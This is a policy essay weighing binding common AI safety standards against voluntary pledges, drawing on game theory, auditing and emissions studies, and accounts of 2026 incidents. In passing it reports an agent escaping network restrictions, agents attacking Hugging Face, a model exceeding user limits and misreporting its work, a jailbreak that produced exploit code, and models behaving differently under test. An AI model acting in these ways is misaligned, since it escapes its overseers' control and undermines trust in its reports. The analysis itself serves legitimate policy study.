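AI auditing has the same basic conflict of interest, because a company that picks its auditor can avoid strict ones, as a factory in Gujarat could. The experiment also shows that reports can be badly wrong even when the law requires an audit and a regulator reads the results. But nobody knows whether AI auditors are nearly as unreliable. Gujarat's auditors did routine, cheap work for clients who mainly wanted a certificate, while METR and Apollo are research groups whose influence depends on their reputation for candor. AI auditors will resemble Gujarat's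 more closely if the accord creates a market of ordinary firms competing on price.

Central payment would be the easiest part to copy. Developers could pay into a fund run by a public body, as large developers already do for New York's new AI office. This would avoid relying on donors, who may have interests of their own and can stop giving.

Random assignment would be harder because the accord has only six signatories and few groups can test a frontier model well, whereas Gujarat had hundreds of plants and many auditors who could do the same job. An embedded team also needs months to learn a company's systems, and companies worry about evaluators moving between rivals. A public body could still choose the auditor from a short list, so that the company couldn't pick a friendly one.

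Re-checks worked in Gujarat because the auditor and the re-checker measured the same physical quantity by the same method and compared it with a legal limit. An AI regulator could similarly re-check a compliance audit by having a second team read a sample of the same test logs. It could re-check a retest if both teams used the same model version, tools and number of attempts. Judgments about whether a model is safe enough have no such common measure or limit, so if two auditors disagree, one of them may be biased, or they may accept different levels of risk.

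A re-checker in the Gujarat experiment could put a probe in the chimney, but an AI auditor has access only to the models, records and employees that the company makes available. Independent payment and random selection would not have resolved the dispute between Apollo and OpenAI. To resolve it, an auditor would need a legal right to see the evidence, such as the full access to records, personnel and systems in the June draft.

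## The case for binding common standards

The argument for binding common standards has four premises:

1. Competition wears voluntary pledges down.
2. Buyers and governments can use test results only if the results are comparable.
3. Pledges miss the companies that do not sign them.
4. Without set rules, governments improvise.

Advocates argue that the law should require every frontier developer to run the same tests and report them in the same way, and should penalize those that don't. They have to show both that the rules should be binding and that they should be common, and an argument can support one of these without supporting the other.

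### 1. Competition wears pledges down

Full testing costs money, and acting on a bad result takes time that a rival can use. Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, each choose between testing fully and cutting corners. Testing fully includes delaying a release when the results are bad. The payoffs are invented and stand for everything a company cares about, including profit, reputation and the harm from accidents.

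| | Birch tests fully | Birch cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Alder tests fully | 3 each | Alder 0, Birch 4 |
| Alder cuts corners | Alder 4, Birch 0 | 1 each |

If Birch tests fully, Alder gets 4 by cutting corners and 3 by testing. If Birch cuts corners, Alder gets 1 by doing the same and 0 by testing. Alder therefore gains 1 by cutting corners whatever Birch does, and Birch is in the same position. Both cut corners and get 1 each, although both would have preferred the 3 they would get if both tested. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A pledge does not help, because a company that has made one still gains 1 by breaking it.

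A penalty can make full testing the better choice. If a company that cuts corners has a chance *p* of being caught and fined *F*, its expected penalty is *pF*. Cutting corners is then worth 4 − *pF* against a rival that tests and 1 − *pF* against one that doesn't. Full testing is worth 3 and 0 in those two cases, so it is better in both once *pF* is above 1. With a fine of 10, the chance of detection has to be above 10%, and with a fine of 2, above 50%. A fine of 1 or less is too small even if detection is certain.

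The same calculation shows roughly what existing laws can deter. If a company with a turnover of €20 billion could gain €100 million by cutting corners, the maximum European fine of €600 million would deter it as long as the chance of paying that fine was above about 17%. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would be far too small even if detection were certain.

These payoffs may be wrong. Mutual testing might be worth 5 to each company, perhaps because customers buy more from an industry they trust, or because one company's accident would bring a crackdown on both. Alder would then do better to test if Birch tests (5 against 4) and to cut corners if Birch does (1 against 0). If Alder believes Birch will test with probability *q*, testing is worth 5*q* on average and cutting corners is worth 4*q* + (1 − *q*), so testing is better when *q* is above 50%.

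In this version, which game theorists call an assurance game, a company that trusts its rival to keep its pledge has no reason to break its own. A credible pledge can create that trust. A small penalty reduces the trust required, and an expected penalty of 0.5 lowers the confidence Alder needs in its rival's pledge from 50% to 25%.

Pledges could survive even with the original payoffs if the companies face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose each company tests until it sees the other cut corners, and then cuts corners forever. A company that cheats gets 4 once and 1 in every later round, while an honest company gets 3 each round, so testing is the better choice if the chance of another round is above one in three. This assumes that the rival notices the cheating. If the rival has only a 10% chance of noticing in each round, the chance of another round has to be above 83%.

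### What the companies wrote about their rivals

Four leading developers have adopted clauses that make their restraint depend on what other companies do. The wording of these clauses is some of the best evidence of which strategic game the developers think they are playing.

Anthropic's clauses are the most detailed. An appendix to version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out commitments for "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its own researchers or double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their precautions and delay its model until it has done so. If a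 single competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but might not delay its model.

These commitments don't cover the case where a close competitor has weak safeguards. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases outside the appendix, but it doesn't promise to. Its reason is that if one developer paused while others moved ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. In the game, the company that tests fully gets 0 in this outcome.

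OpenAI's clause allows it to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that such a release could raise the danger to the world so much that its own safeguards would achieve less. It must first "rigorously" confirm that the release has happened. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, a condition it added to avoid a race to the bottom. The clause dates from April 2025, and OpenAI is now rewriting the framework that contains it, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

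Google DeepMind wrote in 2025 that its adoption of its protocols might depend on whether other organizations in the field adopted similar ones. It reasoned that some precautions have much less value to society unless all relevant developers take them.

In its *Frontier AI Framework* (2025), Meta promised to stop work on a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe if the company could not reduce the risk. A model does not uniquely enable something that people can already do with existing tools, which on an ordinary reading include rivals' models. One careless release by a competitor could therefore put Meta's own model below the threshold for stopping work.

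### Which game the evidence fits

Anthropic's clauses fit an assurance game. The company promises caution only if its rivals are cautious, just as Alder would test only if Birch did when mutual testing is worth 5. In a prisoner's dilemma, Alder would cut corners even if it knew that Birch was testing. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma might publish the same clauses, since it gives up little by promising caution on the condition that all its rivals are cautious if that condition is unlikely to be met.

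Conduct is better evidence, and some of it also fits the assurance game. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI reports that it paused internal training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its safety standards, and that its new requirements slow its releases. It did this without waiting for its rivals to do the same, but only after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, when another accident would have been unusually harmful to the company. The pauses show that a leading developer can stop for a while, but they are weaker evidence of what it would do in a year without such an incident. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that eleven other companies published safety frameworks after Anthropic published its first. This suggests that an example can spread, although publishing a framework is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a model.

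Other evidence suggests that companies are strongly tempted to cut corners. OpenAI's new monitoring adds a computing overhead of about 20%, according to Constantin, and a rival that skipped it could use that computing power for research or customers. After Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, an executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

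Anthropic also writes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". It gave up the old commitment because it expected to face careless competitors, not because it had already had to choose between its pledge and its competitive position. This is evidence that expected competition weakens written pledges, but not that competition has forced Anthropic to release a model it considered unsafe.

On balance, the assurance game fits the leading developers' stated rules better, but the companies don't trust each other enough to cooperate. Anthropic admits that in many cases it will not have enough information to know whether its conditions apply. If Alder cannot see whether Birch tests fully, it may never reach the 50% confidence it needs, even when both companies want to test. The industry also has more than two companies. One that is behind may have more to gain from a shortcut than the leaders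 do, and the leaders have to consider the least trustworthy developer that could catch up with them.

The first premise therefore holds in a weaker form. A pledge needs a penalty behind it in a prisoner's dilemma, and proof that rivals are keeping their own pledges in an assurance game. Neither the penalty nor the proof obviously requires every company to face the same tests. California already penalizes companies for departing from frameworks they wrote themselves, and supporters of that approach could ask for larger fines and more inspectors.

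However, a company can respond to a larger fine by promising less. In the game, "testing fully" means the same thing for both players, but if Alder may define it as 10 attempts at a hacking task and Birch as 50, Alder can test less than Birch and still keep its promise. To prevent this, the law has to set a minimum that companies cannot define for themselves.

### 2. Buyers and governments need comparable results

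The companies' clauses depend on comparisons they cannot yet make reliably. OpenAI must show that its safeguards are still more protective than a rival's, and Anthropic must judge whether its competitors' safety arguments are as strong as its own. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that one developer's view of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". A government official or a hospital choosing a supplier has less expertise than either company and usually sees less of the evidence.

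A company that chooses its own test can also give a misleading picture without stating anything false. Suppose there are five reasonable tests of hacking ability, and each has an independent 80% chance of flagging a certain dangerous model. If a regulator chose one test in advance, there would be a 20% chance of missing the danger. If the company ran all five and published only the most reassuring result, it would have a 67% chance (1 − 0.8^5) of having at least one clean result to publish. A rule could prevent this by naming the test in advance or by requiring the company to publish all five results.

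Anthropic's history is a good argument against fixing the details in law. Its first policy, in 2023, required testers to spend 1% of computing power on elicitation and tests to leave a sixfold buffer before a model could reach a dangerous level. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced both numbers with general requirements, because it had found that specific methods can become outdated and that the science was too immature for a precise buffer. It also stopped specifying evaluations in advance, because its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them beforehand. Anthropic could not keep its own numbers current for much more than a year, and a legislature would probably do worse.

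But those numbers were also useful while they were in force. In its policy updates (2026), Anthropic lists where it fell short in the first year. One round of evaluations finished three days late, some tests lacked basic elicitation such as letting the model reason step by step, and tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It could describe them in such detail because the policy had set specific requirements. Under a general requirement to match the effort of likely attackers, anyone, including Anthropic, would find it harder to tell whether a test with poor elicitation had broken the rule.

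A common standard could require a small core of shared tests and leave companies free to run any others they think useful. A technical body would choose the core tests and replace them as models become too capable for them to be informative. For these tests, the standard would have to specify the model version, the number of attempts and how failures are reported. Buyers and officials could then compare models on one set of figures, and the companies' own tests might still catch dangers that the core tests missed.

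Test results can be compared without a legal pass mark. A reader can learn that one model breaks into a test network twice as often as another even if no law sets an acceptable rate. Companies could also agree on shared tests voluntarily. The case for making them mandatory is that the developer with the worst result has the most to gain by staying out, and the comparison would then lack the result that matters most.

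### 3. Pledges miss the companies that do not sign

A voluntary pledge covers only the companies that join. Microsoft and Amazon are not part of the White House accord, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot did not sign the Seoul commitments. These gaps matter more in AI than in many industries because an attacker needs only one capable model with weak safeguards, from any developer.

The best-studied pledges of this kind come from the chemical industry. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and badly damaged the industry's reputation. The main American trade association responded in the late 1980s with the Responsible Care programme. Members had to commit to codes of practice on matters such as pollution, accident prevention and worker safety, but for years the programme had no outside checks and no explicit penalty for ignoring them.

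Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation without Sanctions*, compared the toxic emissions of members and non-members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, between 1987 and 1996, adjusting for plant size and the kind of chemicals handled. They found no sign that the programme made members improve faster, and if anything, members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because companies can benefit from the group's reputation without improving their own performance.

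Two later studies complicate this result. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, 2013) used data on more than 3,000 plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried to correct for possible differences between companies that join and those that don't. It found that plants owned by members had about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants owned by non-members. But *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), by the same researchers, found that membership reduced accidents by about 69%.

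One explanation is that a company pays much of the cost of its own accidents, through damaged equipment, injured staff and lost production, while people living nearby bear most of the harm from pollution. If so, a pledge can help companies do what is already in their interest but does little where the harm falls on outsiders. An AI developer would have good reason to stop its agents from damaging its own systems, but less reason to pay for tests that protect strangers from a weapon or cyberattack that no one may ever trace to its model.

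The association added compulsory certification by outside auditors to Responsible Care in the 2000s, after the period these studies cover, so the findings describe a weaker programme than the present one. They apply better to the Seoul commitments, which have no outside checks, than to the White House accord, which requires an external auditor.

This evidence has a more basic weakness as support for the third premise. The studies show that signing a pledge without sanctions may not improve a company's conduct, but they do not show that the companies outside the pledge were the dangerous ones. On pollution, the non-members did better. Michael Lenox and Jennifer Nash (2003), in *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection*, found that heavier polluters were more likely to join Responsible Care, while a forestry programme that could expel violators attracted cleaner companies. A list of signatories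 may therefore be a poor guide to which companies are safe, unless violators can be expelled.

Binding laws also have gaps. The main duties in California's law apply only to large developers, and no American state can inspect a laboratory in Beijing. Once a company has published a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy, and a later order cannot recall those copies. But a law can still cover every company that sells in its market, as the European Union's rules do. A company that refuses to comply can lose access to that market, whereas it loses nothing by refusing a pledge.

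Universal coverage is a reason to make rules binding, whatever they require. A disclosure law that applied to every frontier developer would close the gap in coverage as completely as a testing law would.

### 4. Without set rules, governments improvise

In June 2026 the United States took two leading AI models off the market without a law on AI safety. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June with strong safeguards against hacking. It had given Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Freifeld of Reuters quotes a person close to the company who said that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

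Amazon researchers then found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It led the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. At 5:21pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, the company needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone.

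According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, the letter gave no details of the security concern. The letter's legal basis was export control law, which governs the sale of sensitive goods and technology abroad. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds: a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies, and a rule against exports that risk reaching military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm found no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person in the world. The Commerce Department had also advised for years that remote access to software is not an export.

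On 26 June Lutnick relaxed the order to let a list of trusted American organizations use Mythos 5, and on 30 June he lifted the controls on both models. In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

The most important technical question was whether Fable 5 was any more dangerous than its competitors. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tried, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. None of these other models faced an order. Anthropic is an interested party, and the government has not published its own analysis, but more than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company's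 position.

In a letter released by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick whether the department had evaluated all models against the same standard and which criteria it would use to lift the restriction. At a hearing in July, the head of export controls, Jeffrey Kessler, said that the order rested on the government's own assessment of the risks. He said other departments had not reviewed it because an order issued by this kind of letter does not require such a review (S&P Global, 2026).

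Kessler also offered a partial defence. He doubted that more regulation means more national security, and he said companies now know that the government has tools to limit a model's spread if they ignore the voluntary path set out in the June executive order. A defender could add that officials acted within days of the release, faster than any rulemaking could have. If the jailbreak had been as serious as they feared, a slower procedure might have left a dangerous tool publicly available. Officials may also have had concerns that no safety test would cover. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a single-source report that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos.

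The need for speed justifies an emergency power, but the criteria for using it should still be written down. A statute could let officials suspend a model at once and still require them to give reasons, apply the same test to comparable models and say what would end the suspension. The European Commission can already keep a model off the market on preliminary evidence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) argues that, without broader safety rules, the Commerce Department may have no option except one-off private orders. Hoefer warns that such orders can pile up into a set of rules that nobody designed or debated.

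Anthropic draws a similar conclusion. It accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and it wants the rules written into regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers. It also points out that the industry has no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is, which leaves governments without a standard for when to act. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it has begun to draft one that scores a jailbreak on four questions:

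- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much skill and effort an attacker needs to use it
- how easily other people could find it.

If Anthropic's account is right, the Amazon technique would have scored low on at least the first question, because weaker models could do the same. If officials and companies had already agreed on such a scale, their dispute in June would have been about a score, which a second laboratory could have checked over a weekend. Officials might still have overruled the result, because no testing standard can stop a government from using its other powers. To rule out another order like this one, a law would have to limit those powers expressly.

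### What each premise supports

Only the second premise directly supports common tests, and it supports shared tasks, elicitation and reporting but not a common pass mark. The third supports binding rules of any kind, including a disclosure law that covers everyone. The Responsible Care studies support sanctions for companies that break their commitments, which a government could impose while each company still wrote its own rules. The fourth premise supports a legal procedure for suspending a model and a common scale for judging failures of safeguards, but not standardizing every test of a model's abilities.

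The case for a common threshold, at which every developer must add safeguards or withhold a model, therefore depends almost entirely on what kind of competition developers face. If it is a prisoner's dilemma, companies that set their own thresholds will be under pressure to loosen them, and only a threshold they cannot change will last. If it is an assurance game, reliable evidence of what rivals are doing may be enough, and requiring companies to disclose comparable test results could provide it.

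## The case for voluntary commitments

Most people who prefer voluntary commitments accept that frontier models can be dangerous. They argue that compulsory common tests would come too early or do harm of their own. Different people hold different parts of the case:

1. The tests are too immature to write into law. Reason Foundation holds a version of this view, and Anthropic gave a similar reason for taking fixed numbers out of its own policy.
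2. Pledges take effect sooner than rules. US road-safety officials argued this in 2016 about automatic braking in cars.
3. Companies already hold back unsafe models. OpenAI says that it sets a particularly high bar for release.
4. Binding rules favor large firms and encourage companies to train for the test. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman, has accused leading developers of using safety rules to lock out competitors.
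5. Strict national rules hand the lead to rivals abroad. The Trump administration is the main proponent of this argument.

### 1. The tests are too immature to write into law

In autumn 2024, government institutes in the United States, Britain and Singapore ran the same tests on the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and got different scores. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) had set up the exercise to learn how its members could test together. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, Singapore's institute first scored the model at 89.9%, the British institute at 94.8% and the American one at 96.4%. All three had given the model eight worked examples, and the American and Singaporean institutes had used the same eight. The teams compared their code and the model's answers and found that they had allowed different lengths of reasoning and extracted the final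 answer in different ways. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

The institutes also got different results on a second benchmark, though none of them had made a mistake. SQuAD 2.0 is a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the text. The model scored 73.3 out of 100 in the British institute's test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 82.7 in the American one. The American institute had written detailed instructions and asked the model to reason step by step, while the other two had given it only basic instructions. If the pass mark had been 80, the model would have passed only the American test.

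Both benchmarks are simple and long established. Tests of agents, which matter more for frontier dangers, proved harder to run. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a later exercise by institutes from eight countries and the European Commission. One part tested whether two AI agents would commit fraud or leak private information, using 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Two other models and human reviewers judged what the agents had done. One AI judge disagreed with the humans on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. The AI judges were usually more lenient, and they classified a user's request to move money from stolen accounts to a personal one as harmless.

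People also disagreed with one another about borderline tasks, such as whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymizing it. A law could require human judges, but the results would still depend on how it instructed them.

In the other part of the exercise, testers from Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models on two public sets of hacking tasks, Intercode and Cybench. The choice of tasks affected the results most. One model solved about two-thirds of the Intercode tasks but about a tenth of the Cybench tasks. Some failures had little to do with the models' ability. One task told the agent to use a file called encrypt.txt when the file was named encrypt.py, and four of ten attempts failed because of it. A search of the Intercode records found signs of faults in the test environment in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. A more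 capable model could probably have worked around many of these faults, but a faulty test can make a dangerous model look safe.

Other settings mattered less than the testers expected. Rewording the instructions or taking away one of the agent's tools made no significant difference, and doubling the token limit barely helped. The token limit may matter more for stronger models, since a higher limit did help GPT-5.5 in AISI's tests. Models can also sometimes recognize a test and behave differently in it, as Bengio and colleagues warn, and agreement among testers would not solve that problem.

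Supporters of common standards can also use much of this evidence. By sharing their code, the three institutes cut the gap between their highest and lowest math scores from 6.5 points to 1.6 within about two months. With a standard, they would have known from the start how long to let the model reason and how to read its answers.

But a standard can also make testers agree on a score that is a poor measure of danger. Every laboratory could run Cybench the same way and still not know whether a model can break into a hardened browser. Too much uniformity can even hide abilities, since a prompt that suits one model may keep another from showing what it can do. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the same international network under its new name, recommends the same scoring rules for every model but not always the same prompts.

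How long the tests remain too immature depends partly on the standards bodies, whose work is at very different stages:

- NAAIMES finished its first guidance in July 2026. It covers tests that software or another model grades automatically. It leaves out attacks on safeguards, tests of a model's tendencies, human uplift trials and the interpretation of results, and it refers readers elsewhere for the special problems of testing agents. The network plans to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).
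- NIST, the parent agency of CAISI, took comments until March 2026 on AI 800-2, a draft guide to benchmark tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". The agency has finished AI 800-3, on statistical methods for benchmark results, which it announced in NIST's *New Report*. A further draft, AI 200-2, helps organizations build their own tests instead of relying on one-size-fits-all ones, as ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) explains.
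- CAISI, under its new name CAISSI, issued ten voluntary practices in October 2026 with two security agencies. They cover what to do when an agent breaks its operator's rules during training or testing, including how to confirm that it is contained before work resumes, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.
- ISO and IEC, the main international standards bodies, published ISO/IEC 42001 in 2023. It covers how an organization manages its AI work, and a company can obtain a certificate for following it, but it contains no test of what a model can do.
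- CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are writing standards for the AI Act's "high-risk" uses of AI, which are mostly separate from its rules for general-purpose models. In February they aimed to publish by late 2026, according to Christoph (2026), in *The EU’s Real AI Leverage*.
- MLCommons, an industry consortium, has released AILuminate, a safety benchmark with twelve categories of hazard. It is a finished common test, but it checks a chatbot's answers to prompts, not what an agent can do over many hours.

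None of these bodies has finished developing a method for the kind of test that mattered most for GPT-6 Astra, in which an agent attacked real products for more than a day. The first premise is therefore a good argument against setting compulsory pass marks today for the dangers of frontier models.

This argument is much weaker against compulsory reporting. Christoph proposes that companies keep their own methods but describe them in one format, which would cover the model version, the testers' access, the elicitation methods, the statistics and the dangers tested for. A regulator in another country could then decide whether to accept a test without repeating it. Companies already have this information, so a law could require the format before anyone agrees on the best test.

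### 2. Pledges take effect sooner than rules

Automatic emergency braking applies a car's brakes when its sensors detect an imminent crash and the driver does not react. In September 2015, the US road-safety agency, NHTSA, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group, challenged carmakers to make it standard. Six months later, 20 manufacturers with more than 99% of the US market promised to make it standard on nearly all light vehicles by the production year that began in September 2022. NHTSA estimated that this would happen three years sooner than it would through regulation, according to IIHS (2016).

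Ten of the 20 manufacturers had kept their promise by August 2020, according to IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule*, and all 20 had by August 2023. The annual figures in IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023) suggest that the deadline mattered. In the final year, General Motors raised the share of its light vehicles with automatic emergency braking from 73% to 98%, and Porsche from 70% to 96%.

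The test was easy to pass, however. Cars were tested at 12 and 25 mph, and needed to slow by only 10 mph in one test or 5 mph in both. A car could pass even if it hit the target at 15 mph in the 25 mph test. It would then have 36% of the energy it had before braking, because a car's energy rises with the square of its speed. The pledge did not cover pedestrians, and manufacturers attested to their own results. Even so, IIHS found that systems combining a warning with automatic braking cut rear-end crashes by half.

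Congress ordered a federal standard in 2021, and in May 2024 NHTSA issued one much stricter than the pledge. The table compares the two, using the account of the rule in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026).

| | 2016 pledge | 2024 federal rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | 20 manufacturers | Every manufacturer |
| Braking for other vehicles | Slow by 10 mph in one test or 5 mph in both | Avoid the collision completely at up to 62 mph |
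| Braking for pedestrians | Not required | Required in daylight and darkness |
| If a car fails | No penalty | The manufacturer may not sell it |
| Deadline for light vehicles | Production year ending August 2023 | September 2029 for major manufacturers |
| Result | All 20 manufacturers met it | Not yet in force |

The carmakers' association sued in January 2025, arguing that the rule was practically impossible to meet with available technology, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*. The case is on hold. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline to September 2031. The agency's tests of 2025 models had found that current systems struggle at high speeds and in low light, as CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports. Land Line's *NHTSA* describes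 the extension as decided, but it is a proposal, so the legal deadline is still 2029.

If NHTSA adopts the change, the rule will take effect eight years after the manufacturers met their pledge. The voluntary route saved less time than that, because the rule demands much more than the pledge did. In 2016, NHTSA thought a regulation could take effect in 2025 at the earliest, only about two years after the manufacturers finished. The pledge may also have reduced the pressure for a rule. Waiting also does harm, since NHTSA expects the stricter standard to save at least 360 lives and prevent 24,000 injuries a year.

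The braking pledge is good evidence that voluntary promises can work quickly, but it differed greatly from most AI pledges. All 20 manufacturers accepted the same test and the same deadline, and IIHS published each one's progress. They were adding a technology that already worked, and crash data showed its benefits. The Seoul commitments also had a deadline, but each AI company set its own thresholds. The braking case therefore supports voluntary common tests much more than letting each company write its own tests.

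IIHS also did not treat the pledge as a substitute for law. It asked NHTSA to require braking for pedestrians in the dark because IIHS research had found that existing systems performed poorly. When NHTSA did so in 2024, IIHS's president, David Harkey, welcomed the rule but called the long wait for compliance unnecessary, according to Carrier Management (2024).

### 3. Companies already hold back unsafe models

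On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had planned to launch the model in October. GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its predecessor at finishing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits its users set. It could continue without asking permission or use outside services when that was unsafe, and it was less reliable at explaining what it had done, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

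A model that gives up less easily at an obstacle may also be more likely to push past a limit it should respect. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, called this a trade-off (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

OpenAI made this decision during a pause in training and evaluating its most capable models, which lasted from 20 September to 1 October. The pause came after an agent got through a gap in its network restrictions and gained limited internet access.

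The threat of legal action may have influenced both decisions. By then, the EU could fine OpenAI and had sent it questions, and the FTC was investigating the company. California's subpoena and lawsuit came later, but OpenAI could have expected something like them after the attack on Hugging Face.

But no American law clearly required OpenAI to shelve the model, and both California's law and the EU code let each company decide how much risk is acceptable. The law may have made another accident look more expensive without determining what OpenAI should do with this model.

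OpenAI would also have had a commercial reason to hold the agent back, even without a regulator, because an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a bad product. The pause is harder to explain commercially because customers were not using the research model, though another escape could have damaged OpenAI's reputation.

OpenAI did release the earlier GPT-6 Astra, although it had rated the model Critical for hacking. Customers value hacking skill, partly for defense, while other people would suffer much of the harm from its misuse. The two decisions resemble what happened in the chemical industry, where members of Responsible Care had fewer accidents but did not pollute less. Two decisions are too few to establish a pattern, though, and OpenAI had judged GPT-6 Astra's safeguards sufficient.

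Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to limit access to Claude Mythos Preview is better evidence that companies restrain themselves. Many customers would have wanted the model, the danger was mainly to outsiders, and no law required Anthropic to withhold it from general release. The decision also came before the June executive order and that summer's agent incidents.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for its decision but argues that a private company should not be making it. A defender of voluntary commitments could reply that a developer knows its model best and that the EU's AI Office has only a small safety team. But a developer also has the most to gain from a release, and it can decide that its own limit does not apply, as xAI did with its limit on lying.

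If companies keep voluntary commitments partly because they fear legislation, those commitments work better while legislation remains a threat. A government that promised never to regulate would remove one of the companies' reasons to comply.

### 4. Binding rules favor large firms and encourage training for the test

A compulsory test takes up a larger share of a small developer's revenue than of a large one's. If testing a model cost $5 million, for example, that would be 0.01% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion a year, 1% for one that earns $500 million and 10% for one that earns $50 million.

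The newsletter AI Central argues that leading developers are campaigning for safety rules because of these costs. The signatories of the White House accord already had safety teams, outside evaluators and board oversight. If Congress turned the accord's four layers into law, these companies would already comply with rules they had written. Smaller firms and developers of open-weight models would still have to build the same arrangements. AI Central reports that Ferguson has publicly called the campaign a "moat" strategy, meaning one that uses compliance costs to keep competitors out.

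However, a company's support for a rule doesn't prove that the rule is bad. A developer that wanted to test carefully but feared careless rivals would ask for the same rule.

Lawmakers can also protect small firms from the cost. California applies its main duties only to developers with revenue above $500 million, but a small company may also build a dangerous model. A shared fund could avoid this problem. The three companies in the example could pay for all three tests if each contributed about 0.03% of its revenue. The largest would pay roughly $15 million and the smallest roughly $15,000.

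Large firms can capture voluntary standards too. The Cato Institute, which supports the accord, concedes that smaller companies had no say in rules that may eventually govern them. In a public rulemaking, they could at least file objections. Cato sees an advantage in letting companies choose auditors who don't have a government license, because licensing has its own problems. But auditors chosen by the companies they audit may be lenient, as those who audited Gujarat's factories were.

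A company that trains for the test may raise its score without reducing the danger. Volkswagen, for example, sold diesel cars with software that recognized the official emissions test and turned on the full pollution controls only then. The cars met the legal limit in the laboratory but exceeded it on the road. US regulators exposed the scheme in 2015.

An AI developer could cause a similar problem without meaning to deceive anyone. Suppose a law requires a model to refuse at least 95 of 100 published requests for help with weapons. A model trained on those requests might refuse all 100 but still answer 30% of similar requests that are not on the list. NAAIMES warns that models can score higher on a benchmark they have trained on than they would on unseen data.

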